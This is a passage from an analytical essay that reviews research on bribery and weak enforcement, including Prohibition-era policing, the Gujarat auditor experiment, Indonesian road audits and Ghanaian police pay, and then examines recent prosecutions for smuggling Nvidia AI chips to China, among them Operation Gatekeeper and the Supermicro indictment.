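Before 1981, California's convictions closely match those of its synthetic counterpart, and the gap in 1984 and 1985 is large. But California already had almost six times as many convictions as its counterpart in 1981, the year crack arrived. Few of those can have been for corruption caused by crack, since the average delay between detection and conviction is just under two years, according to a figure cited by Flamini and colleagues.

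They checked the result in three ways. Repeating the procedure for each of the 29 other states, as if crack had arrived there in 1981, produced no gap as large as California's. Pretending that crack had reached California before 1981 produced no gap. When they left out Alaska and Ohio, which hardly resemble California, the comparison states became Louisiana, New Jersey and Massachusetts, and the result was similar.

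### What the convictions measure

California was the only state in the study that received crack early, so anything else that raised convictions there in 1984 would look like an effect of crack. The comparison with 29 other states only partly guards against this. Even if crack had no effect, one of the 30 states would have the largest gap, and California was the most likely to have it because Flamini and colleagues used the number of convictions rather than the rate per person. The 29 states did not include New York, Texas or Florida, and the largest of them, Ohio, had less than half of California's population.

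The date of crack's arrival in a state is also uncertain, because it is defined as the first of two consecutive years in which the state reported cocaine deaths. The whole country recorded only eight such deaths in 1981, so one or two death certificates could have moved a state's date. The deaths may also have been caused by powder cocaine rather than crack.

The biggest problem is that convictions depend on prosecutors as well as on corruption. Flamini and colleagues reply that California had about as many police officers per person as other states between 1980 and 1984. But they cite estimates that federal prosecutors handle 80% to 94% of public corruption cases, so the number of local police is weak evidence of how hard anyone looked for corrupt officials.

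Convictions of federal officials nationwide rose from 147 in 1982 to 424 in 1983. The Public Integrity Section attributed the rise to federal prosecutors' greater focus on corruption in the federal government and more consistent reporting of cases against low-level employees. Both changes could raise the number of recorded convictions even if corruption did not increase.

Because the study uses raw counts, a change like this could produce much of the result. If better reporting added 2.5 convictions per million people in every state, California, with about 24 million people, would see its count rise from 12 to 72. The three states in the synthetic California had a weighted average population of about 4.5 million, so the synthetic count would rise only from 12 to 23. California would then appear to have about three times as much corruption as expected, even though reporting had improved equally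 in every state.

California's share of national convictions suggests the same thing. In 1980 the state had about a tenth of the country's population but only 3% of the convicted officials. By 1985 it had 12% of them. California may have gone from unusually few convictions to about the number expected for its population. However, better reporting doesn't fit the timing perfectly, since the national jump came in 1983 and California's came a year later.

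The cases had little visible connection to drugs. The Public Integrity Section's report for 1984 described a sample of the year's most significant prosecutions. The Californian defendants included 17 postal workers convicted of stealing mail or postal funds, six Navy procurement officers who took bribes from suppliers, and nine people convicted over poker clubs in the cities of Bell and Commerce. These 32 people account for more than a third of California's 88 convictions that year. The other 56 may include people whom drug dealers had bribed, but the study does not count them separately.

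The 1984 figures also seem to include private citizens convicted alongside officials, since the district totals add up to about 935 but only 677 officials were convicted. This shows that the data are rough, but it doesn't explain the rise, because the 1985 figures cover officials alone and California's count is still 88.

Other researchers have warned against reading such figures as a measure of corruption. Archambeault and Elmore (1983), in *Federal Prosecution of Public Officials*, attributed the large increase in indictments after Watergate to prosecutors' zeal. TRAC's *Official Corruption Prosecutions Have Increased*, an analysis of federal prosecution records, makes the same point about a more recent rise.

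Convictions in California did increase, and crack may have contributed. Drug money certainly corrupted some American police in those years. The Public Integrity Section's report for 1985 mentions a dealer in Dayton, Ohio, who paid local police officers $190,000 for protection and advance information about investigations. But the study is only weak evidence that crack tripled corruption in California, and the figure would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of another ban. A study of convictions per person, limited to cases that involved drugs, would be more persuasive.

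### Coca and corruption in Bolivia

*The effect of coca and FDI on the level of corruption* (Bojanic, 2014, *Latin American Economic Review*) studies Bolivia, where farmers grow coca, the raw material for cocaine. Bojanic argues that a strict coca policy gives growers and others in the trade a reason to bribe officials, for example to file false reports about how much coca they have destroyed, and that a more permissive policy should therefore reduce corruption. He also expected foreign direct investment (FDI) to reduce it.

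Bolivia's coca policy changed considerably over the period he studied, January 1993 to December 2012. A 1988 law recognized traditional uses of coca, such as chewing the leaves, but made it a crime to process them into drugs. In 1998 the government began Plan Dignidad, an eradication campaign that had effectively ended by 2001. Evo Morales, the head of the coca growers' union, became president in 2006 and allowed more legal planting.

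Bojanic used monthly data and measured corruption by dividing a rating from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service for investors, by GDP. He used the price of coca leaves in the Chapare region to measure the state of the coca market. In his main estimates, a doubling of the coca price was associated with a fall of about 2% to 4% in corruption relative to GDP over the whole period, but with a rise of about 7% from 1993 to 2001. More foreign investment was also associated with less corruption, though in his main estimates this was clear only for the whole period.

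Bojanic concludes that eradication encouraged corruption in the 1990s and that a freer market reduced it later. But either policy can lead to a high coca price, since eradication makes coca scarce and a permissive policy may let more buyers into the market. Bojanic takes the high prices of the 2000s as a sign of permissiveness because production was rising too. His interpretation of the price therefore depends on a separate account of the policy in each period, which the price alone cannot confirm.

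Dividing by GDP causes a more serious problem. If experts gave Bolivia the same rating every month while its economy doubled, Bojanic's measure of corruption would halve. His estimate that corruption falls by about 1.2% when income per person rises by 1% may therefore reflect little more than this arithmetic. The rating itself moved in the opposite direction from his conclusion. It was lowest (2.5 out of 6) in September and October 2001, at the end of the strict period, and highest (4.5) in the second half of 2012, after years of permissive policy. Bojanic writes that he got similar results without dividing by GDP, but he does not print them.

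His statistical tests also suggest that all the series drift over time instead of returning to a stable average. Two such series can appear closely related even when neither affects the other. For example, Bolivian coca prices might appear related to almost anything that grew between 1993 and 2012. He reports no test that would rule this out.

The study also only partly separates the effects of coca from those of its illegality. Cocaine was illegal throughout, and United Nations estimates cited by Bojanic indicate that most Chapare coca probably went into it. He therefore compares stricter and looser enforcement against farmers rather than a banned product with a legal one. A farmer who no longer fears eradication has less reason to pay an official, but a trafficker still needs protection for his laboratory and shipments.

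It therefore remains unclear whether a less criminalized coca market reduces corruption. Bojanic's more modest claim, that such a market need not increase corruption, is plausible because fewer people would need to buy protection, but the record of ratings is weak evidence for it.

### Voters who stopped wanting Prohibition

A ban can also fail without anyone taking a bribe. García-Jimeno (2016) argues in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* that local enforcement of American Prohibition weakened because voters changed their minds about how enforcement affected crime.

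In his model, people have moral views about alcohol, which change slowly, and beliefs about whether a ban will cause crime, which can change quickly. Each city decides how strictly to enforce the law, and people revise their beliefs about crime after seeing how many homicides follow. If strict enforcement seems to bring more murders, support for it falls even among people who still disapprove of drinking, and the city relaxes it. Crime then falls, but alcohol becomes easier to get.

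García-Jimeno fitted this model to data on police spending, homicides, arrests for drunkenness and alcohol laws in American cities. The main sample covers 66 cities from 1911 to 1936. States went dry at different times before national Prohibition, so he could compare cities under a ban with cities not yet under one. He attributes a 15% increase in the homicide rate to Prohibition enforcement. As cities later relaxed enforcement, the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its former size.

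An earlier draft, García-Jimeno (2011), explains why enforcement followed local opinion. The federal government expected cities and states to do most of the enforcement, and their police, prosecutors and judges often depended on voters. A judge in dry Oklahoma said that no candidate for sheriff could win if people knew he intended to enforce Prohibition. Judges and juries were also often lenient. A sheriff who let a speakeasy stay open because he feared losing an election failed to enforce the law without being bribed.

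In state and local votes on alcohol, the share against Prohibition rose by about 30 percentage points in the Northeast, 20 in the Midwest and West, and 10 in the South. The House of Representatives approved the Prohibition amendment by 278 votes to 126, and later approved the amendment repealing it by a similar margin, 288 to 121.

García-Jimeno's (2016) *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Moral Conflict"* gives simpler year-by-year estimates. Arrests for drunkenness, which had averaged about 19 per 1,000 people before 1920, were lower by 8 in the first year of a ban and by 12 in the fourth. By the thirteenth year they were only 4 lower, though that estimate is very imprecise. The police may have arrested fewer drunks because they cared less about drunkenness, but there is some evidence that alcohol was scarcer. Before 1920, arrests in dry cities fell further when neighbouring states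 also went dry, which cut off a source of liquor without changing the cities' own laws. This effect was clear in the larger samples of more than 200 cities, but not in the main sample of 66.

The homicide data give the model less support. Over the first fourteen years of a ban, the estimated differences from the expected homicide rate range from about 3 per 100,000 people below it in the fourth year to about 2 above it in the eighth, and none is clearly different from zero. Estimates for later years come only from the cities with the longest bans. These are all below the expected rate, by as much as 7 per 100,000 in the nineteenth year, and several are clearly different from zero. The 15% figure therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how enforcement affects crime.

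The two versions of the study also differ considerably on the size of the alcohol market. The draft estimated that supply fell by about 35% at its lowest point, leaving 65% of the old market. In the published version, the market was at only 60% of its old size even after recovering. Both versions show the market shrinking and then partly recovering, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

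Police spending is a poor measure of how strictly a city enforced Prohibition. Spending per person rose for about a decade after a ban began, then fell. This could mean that voters wanted more enforcement for longer than the change in opinion suggests, or that cities needed more police for other crimes. A bribed officer also draws the same salary as an honest one, so a city could spend more on its police while getting less enforcement.

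### Telling bribery from lost support

Corruption and public opposition to Prohibition would both produce weak enforcement and plenty of liquor. García-Jimeno did not measure bribes, and his model assumes that a city gets the enforcement its voters choose. If bootleggers were paying the police to ignore them, he could have mistaken the result for a change in what voters wanted. The Wickersham Commission documented corruption, but its evidence does not show how strictly officers would have enforced an unpopular law if they had been honest.

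The payments are one way to tell the difference. Speakeasy owners have no reason to pay police who don't intend to raid them, so Olmstead's promises of money to the Seattle police suggest that he still feared enforcement. Bribery may well be most common where the public is divided over a ban, with enough support to make raids a real threat but too little for people to report officers who take money.

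Police who follow public opinion will tend to leave all popular speakeasies alone, while bribed police will protect those that pay and may raid their competitors. Lost public support should be visible in election results, budgets and acquittals, while bribery should leave officials with money they can't explain. A researcher could compare cities that voted similarly on Prohibition but had different profits from liquor. Weaker enforcement where profits were higher would point to bribery.

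Loss of public support for a ban can also make officers cheaper to bribe. An officer who sees nothing wrong with the trade has a lower dishonesty cost, in Olken and Pande's term, and juries that will not convict reduce his risk in taking money. News of bribery may in turn persuade voters that the ban is not worth keeping. García-Jimeno's model leaves out this effect because its voters learn only from homicides.

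Higher pay and more audits might stop officers from selling protection, but they would do little about a sheriff whose voters want him not to enforce the ban. Enforcement in his county would require outside pressure, such as from federal agents who do not depend on local votes, or a narrower law that local people would support.

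## Experiments on making inspectors and police honest

Reformers often propose higher pay and more audits to stop officers from selling protection, but court files and historical records rarely show whether these remedies work. Governments tend to change several things at once after a scandal, as the United States did in the Prohibition service in 1927, and nobody has counted the bribes before and after. Some economists have therefore changed the incentives of some enforcers but not others, usually choosing them by lottery, and measured the results.

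### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

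An auditor could lose his certificate for a false report, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in work without an explicit bribe. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

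The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid him a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

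Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the rechecks found that only 56% were. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Auditors reported some very clean plants as dirtier than they were, probably because it was cheaper to make up a reading just below the limit than to take one. Under the new rules, the gap between the reported and true share of passes shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5.

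Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. This supports Henry Anderson's view that the Prohibition agents' position mattered more than their character, though an auditor who wants repeat business is under much less pressure than an agent whom a gang is trying to bribe.

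About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.3 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that fall would equal about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average effect, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings.

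The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, did nearly all of the cleaning up. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit tenfold. Honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, and they would probably have achieved little if the regulator had also been taking money from the plants.

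In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues know of, companies hire their own auditors. The question of who should choose and pay auditors also applies to outside evaluators inside AI companies.

### Separating assignment, pay and rechecks

The Gujarat experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, so every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that any one change would work alone. An auditor paid from a common fund would still have a reason to please the plant if the plant chose him. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers as before, or hand some of the fee back to the plant.

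Some evidence exists on the separate parts, but none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell gradually during the first year, as the plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The jump suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. However, the researchers had also just shown the auditors how the first year's readings would have scored, and some auditors may have changed their behaviour because they realized how easily a recheck could expose them.

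The rechecks probably made auditors more accurate even where they did not affect the auditors' pay. When the colleges began to recheck plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a client rechecked became more accurate at those plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The higher fee mainly paid for the work of testing and was not much of a wage premium. It brought auditors about 21,000 rupees more than the average price under the old rules, but taking and analysing real samples cost them about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings. An honest auditor under the new rules earned slightly less per audit, on average, than a dishonest one under the old rules. An inspectorate can fail for lack of money even if all of its inspectors would refuse a bribe, because they have to guess at any readings they can't afford to take.

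Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warned that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

### Certain audits and uncertain punishment

The rechecks in Gujarat were part of a package, but Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits more directly, in 608 Indonesian villages about to surface a road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. Local officials could steal some of it by billing for gravel that never arrived or for work that villagers had done for free.

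Normally a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Before construction began, 283 of the villages learned that they were certain to be audited and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Olken assigned these audits at random by subdistrict, because officials in neighbouring villages talk to one another.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost in honest construction.

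About 28% of the road money was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with about 19% in the audited villages. The estimated reduction of 8.5 percentage points is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and it is only 4.8 points in one version of the analysis. The reduction is clearer when Olken includes culverts and other small works that went with the roads. Overall, he estimates that audits cut the missing share by about eight points, or roughly $700 per village.

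An audit does not always lead to punishment, which may explain why officials still stole almost a fifth of the money when they knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found a fault in 90% of villages, but it was mostly a missing receipt or an improper tender, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. If one audit in twenty proved theft, the probability to use in the wage-premium condition would be only 0.05, even though every village was audited. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so officials mainly had to fear public shame and losing the next election. Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

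Voters in these villages could punish theft because they wanted the road. García-Jimeno's account of Prohibition suggests that when a ban is unpopular, voters may prefer an official who doesn't enforce it. Publishing the audit could then even help him with voters.

The audits also changed how officials took advantage of the project. Auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it for pay, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, partly because audits did not lead to more jobs for other well-connected villagers, though officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. An inspector who can no longer take cash safely might likewise accept a job for his son.

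Olken also tested whether ordinary people could monitor the spending. In some villages he sent 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither measure clearly reduced total missing spending. Invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, apparently because workers came to demand their own pay, while nobody had the same personal stake in the gravel. A banned trade has even fewer people with a personal reason to complain, since both the buyer and the seller want it to continue.

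Comment forms reduced theft in some cases, but only when schools handed them out rather than village officials, who could pass them to their supporters. A government that wants reports from insiders should probably not let their employers decide who receives the form.

### Doubling police pay in Ghana

In July 2010, Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries, partly to stop them from taking bribes on the roads. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2016) studied the effect using records kept by truck drivers. Drivers on the nearly 1,000 km route between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, noted each stop, how long it took and what they paid. The records cover 2,147 trucks from 2006 to 2012, with 34,869 stops in Ghana, where the average payment was just under $1.

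Every police officer in Ghana got the raise, so this was not a randomized trial. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang instead compared the change in what the police took with the change in what Ghanaian customs officers took, since customs officers stopped the same trucks but got no such raise. They also used officials in Burkina Faso as a comparison. These comparisons remove the effect of anything that affected all the officials on the road, such as busier traffic.

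The police took larger bribes after the raise. Compared with customs officers, they spent 19% longer at each stop and took about 25% more. When Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared stops by the same truck in both countries, they found that bribes rose by about a third. The police also let more trucks pass without paying, 19% compared with 10% before. But they stopped each truck more often, so drivers paid the same number of bribes per trip and the total cost rose.

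Becker and Stigler's theory can explain why bribery did not fall, since Ghana did not increase enforcement when it raised pay. If an officer's chance of dismissal for taking a $1 bribe were one in 100,000, the wage premium would have to be about $100,000 to deter him. A better-paid officer might still become somewhat more careful about whom he asks for money, which would fit the rise in the number of trucks that passed for free.

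The theory does not explain why the police asked for more. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think that officers aim for a certain income and that the raise increased their target. They got the idea from a taxi driver in Accra, who said the raise had made policemen "more important" people who needed an income to match. Officers may also have faced more requests for money from relatives. Records of truck stops can't show what the officers were thinking, so these explanations are guesses.

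The size of the increase is also uncertain, because police bribes had already been rising relative to customs bribes since 2008, and that trend could account for some of it. But Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang got a similar result when they used only the period from July 2009 to the end of 2011, and they found no effect when they repeated the test as if the raise had come a year earlier. Even if the earlier trend explains the whole increase, doubling pay did not reverse that trend.

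A more important limit for the study of bans is that the sample included only drivers whose papers were in order, which was true of only about a third of long-haul trucks on the route. The police were therefore mostly extorting money from people who had apparently done nothing wrong, rather than selling permission to break the law. Smugglers can't risk arguing or waiting as drivers with valid papers can, so the raise might have had a different effect on what they paid, but the data don't include them.

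Elsewhere, some studies associate higher public pay with less corruption and others find no significant effect, according to *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang mention experiments in which people behaved less corruptly when they earned more. Research by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, cited by Duflo and colleagues, may help to reconcile these results. It found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The wage-premium condition implies the same thing, and the finding suggests that a government with little money should pay for audits before raises.

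### Commissions for tax collectors in Pakistan

A government can also pay enforcers for results, as Becker and Stigler proposed. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested this on property tax collectors in Punjab, Pakistan. They assigned 482 tax units by lottery to one of three performance-pay schemes or to a comparison group on ordinary salaries. One scheme rewarded only revenue, and the other two also rewarded things such as taxpayer satisfaction.

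After two years, revenue in units with performance pay was about 10% higher than in the comparison group. The scheme that rewarded revenue alone raised it the most, by about 14%.

But it did not stop bribery. The extra revenue came from a few properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners in these areas paid no more tax than before but reported paying higher bribes.

Suppose a homeowner would owe another $100 in tax if the collector valued his house correctly. A collector on a fixed salary might ignore the error for a $20 bribe. If the collector would earn a $30 commission on the extra tax, he would want at least $50, which the owner would still pay to avoid a $100 bill. If the commission were $90, the collector would want $110, more than the owner would save, so the owner would pay the tax instead. Commissions therefore replace some bribes with tax payments and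 make the remaining bribes larger, much as Polinsky and Shavell's model of rewards predicts.

The state's figures would show only the rise in revenue. An agency that judged its inspectors by the fines they collected could report steady improvement while most violators kept bribing inspectors instead of paying fines.

### Rotating officials in the laboratory

Moving officials from post to post is cheaper than paying them all a large premium, and it might prevent them from building a relationship with a briber. Customs administrations rotate staff between offices for this reason, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In 1998, the German government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts. In *Staff Rotation* (1999), Abbink tested the idea with students in Bonn, using a game he had designed with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner.

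One player acts as a firm and another as an official. The firm can offer the official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, and making any offer costs it 2 talers. If the official accepts, the experimenter triples the gift before passing it on. The official then chooses between an honest decision, which gives both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gives the firm 56 and the official 30 but takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

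If the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers and the official makes the corrupt decision, each of them ends up with 48. Together they gain 24 talers, while the others lose 48. But the official decides after he has the money, and the honest decision pays him 6 talers more. A purely selfish official would keep the bribe and decide honestly, so a selfish firm would pay only if it trusted him to make the corrupt decision.

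Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. An official who accepted one in each of the 30 rounds had about a 9% chance of losing everything. Abbink and his co-authors had found in their original experiment that this risk significantly reduced bribery, whereas the harm to other players had almost no effect. A severe penalty can evidently deter people even if it is unlikely, at least when they know the odds and whoever imposes it cannot be bribed.

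To test rotation, Abbink compared 18 pairs who had played together for all 30 rounds with 54 new players whom he matched at random in every round. With fixed pairs, the average bribe offer was 2.93 talers and officials made the corrupt decision 43% of the time. With rotation, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and corrupt decisions to 14%. Firms offered less because they could not reward a helpful official the next time, and officials who got a bribe were less likely to return the favour.

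In later experiments, staff rotation reduced corruption more consistently among officials than among firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, players in both countries who acted as officials returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers. The Germans who acted as firms also bribed less.

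Rotation would probably work less well in practice than it did in the game. The players were anonymous, so a firm could not ask other firms which officials had kept their word. A bootlegger could ask other bootleggers, or have the departing inspector introduce him to the new one. Abbink also left out the cost of training people for new posts, which would be high where the work is technical, as it was for the government gaugers in American distilleries. His instructions never mentioned bribery, so the players may have felt less guilt than a real official would.

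Gujarat's three-year limit was also a form of rotation, but it did not prevent false reports because each plant chose its new auditor. In Mexico, rotation may have broken up protection rackets, but Snyder and Durán Martínez think it also helped push traffickers towards violence. Rotation seems most promising where someone independent appoints the enforcers and bribers who lose their contacts can't resort to violence.

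### Small bribes and lawful businesses

None of these experiments involved a banned trade with vast profits. The police in Ghana took about a dollar at a time. In Indonesian villages, about $2,000 went missing per road, and several people may have shared it. In Abbink's game, the largest bribe cost the briber 0.27 German marks.

The Gujarat reform is the most encouraging of the field results, and we can estimate how large a bribe it could have withstood from what an audit team stood to lose. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year. With a fee of 45,000 rupees and costs of about 40,000 per plant, it would make a profit of about 75,000 rupees, or $1,500, a year. If a team lost its certificate whenever a recheck exposed a false report, and would otherwise have worked for another ten years, it would lose $15,000 in profit. With a 20% chance of a recheck, the wage-premium condition implies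 that the threat of this loss would deter bribes of up to $3,750.

The owner of a plant with a million dollars invested in it could pay more than that to avoid closure. He may not have needed to, because he could lawfully stay in business by cleaning up his wastewater, as the dirtiest plants did. The owner of an illegal distillery has more reason to pay because he has no lawful way to keep operating.

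The Gujarat rules could withstand larger bribes if the regulator raised fees or rechecked more readings. With the same $15,000 at stake, rechecking 80% of readings would deter bribes of up to $60,000. But whoever does the rechecks could then sell false results too. The colleges that did them had no obvious reason to lie during the two-year experiment, and nobody is known to have offered them large bribes.

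The offenders in these studies were also not violent. A factory owner in Surat could take his business away from an honest auditor, but he did not threaten to kill him. No experiment has tested whether random assignment or rechecks work against the kind of threats that Colombian judges received. Random assignment might make threats harder to arrange if the inspector's name stays secret until he arrives. Rechecks would offer less protection, because a gang that can frighten an inspector can usually also frighten whoever is sent to recheck his work ten days later.

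## Cases from existing controls on AI chips, secrets and evaluations

There is no ban on AI agents to study, but governments and companies already control AI in other ways. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AI companies try to stop their staff from taking secrets to competitors, and two leading laboratories have let outside evaluators work inside them. These controls all depend on people who could gain far more by neglecting their duties than the inspectors and police in the experiments could.

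### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. Authorities also seized over $50 million in chips and cash in the investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper.

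Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing company. They say Gong obtained chips through intermediaries who pretended that the customers were in the United States or another permitted country, and that Yuan recruited people to inspect mislabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Both pleaded not guilty and were facing a jury trial in Houston in March 2026, according to The Wire China.

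Yuan also allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to recover equipment that federal agents had detained. The Justice Department's account of the charges mentions false information but no attempt to bribe anyone.

### The Supermicro indictment

The larger case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant.

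According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, then shipped them to Chinese buyers in unmarked boxes. Its role resembles that of the "cover houses" that received industrial alcohol under Prohibition, because each sale looked legal on paper.

The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the size of this smuggling scheme covers everything the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The only sum the department specifically describes there as diverted is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. New export restrictions were due to begin on 13 May. Liaw had urged the buyer months earlier to "run fast" before that date, according to messages quoted in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling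 $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026).

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027 (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*). Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large.

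Sun's plea establishes his own guilt but not Liaw's or Chang's. Like the traffickers who testified against Honduran politicians, he may hope that cooperating will shorten his sentence.

### Executives, auditors and a deceived inspector

Supermicro's own compliance staff were the first enforcers the alleged scheme had to get past. According to the indictment, as summarized in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had room for all its servers.

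The friendly auditor worked for Supermicro, according to Gerut, and carried out an audit in 2024. A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and Chang prepared for it by filling the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas, and the audit counted 2,107 servers. During the audit, a Supermicro compliance worker was allegedly elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense. This is the closest thing to a bribe in the published accounts of the indictment, though the buyer may only have wanted the worker out of the way.

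In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own inspector. Prosecutors say that Sun put out replicas again and answered the inspector's questions under a false identity. They do not allege that anyone offered the inspector money.

The people allegedly corrupted were company executives and perhaps one or two private auditors. No bribed public official appears in the Justice Department's accounts of Gatekeeper or the Supermicro case.

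The replicas suggest that the conspirators had not bribed the federal inspector, since a bribed inspector would not have needed to see any servers. But this doesn't show that he would have refused a bribe. Deceiving him may have been safer, because an honest inspector could report an attempted bribe but might not notice the replicas. The deception also took a lot of work. Sun allegedly estimated that the August operation would require about 100 people, as well as forklifts, meals and a shuttle bus.

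Schemes with a bribed inspector are also less likely to end in court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of smuggling schemes involve a bribed official, and that investigators uncover 2% of those schemes but 20% of the rest. Only about one in 21 detected schemes would involve a bribed official, and a sample of five detected schemes would include none about 78% of the time. We therefore can't infer from a handful of prosecutions how many officials take bribes.

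Smugglers may also have had few officials to bribe. In a separate Los Angeles case, prosecutors said that the goods were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. No official had to approve the exports, so there was nobody to bribe for a licence. China, where the chips were going, had no duty to enforce an American rule.

That began to change on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department said that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. The rule should make it harder to send chips through a front company in Southeast Asia. But it also lets officials approve or refuse the export of thousands of chips at a time, so a favourable decision will be worth more than before.

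### Compliance staff who work for the seller

Supermicro earned money from the same orders that its compliance team was supposed to question. The auditors in Gujarat faced similar pressure from the factories that hired them, but Supermicro's compliance workers also had senior colleagues whose job was to increase sales.

Supermicro says it was a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the accused had deceived the company and violated its policies. In August, the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The indictment partly supports this account, because the compliance team did stop shipments and the conspirators allegedly went to great trouble to fool it. The indictment also suggests that a compliance team has little power if a senior executive can get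 its decisions reversed.

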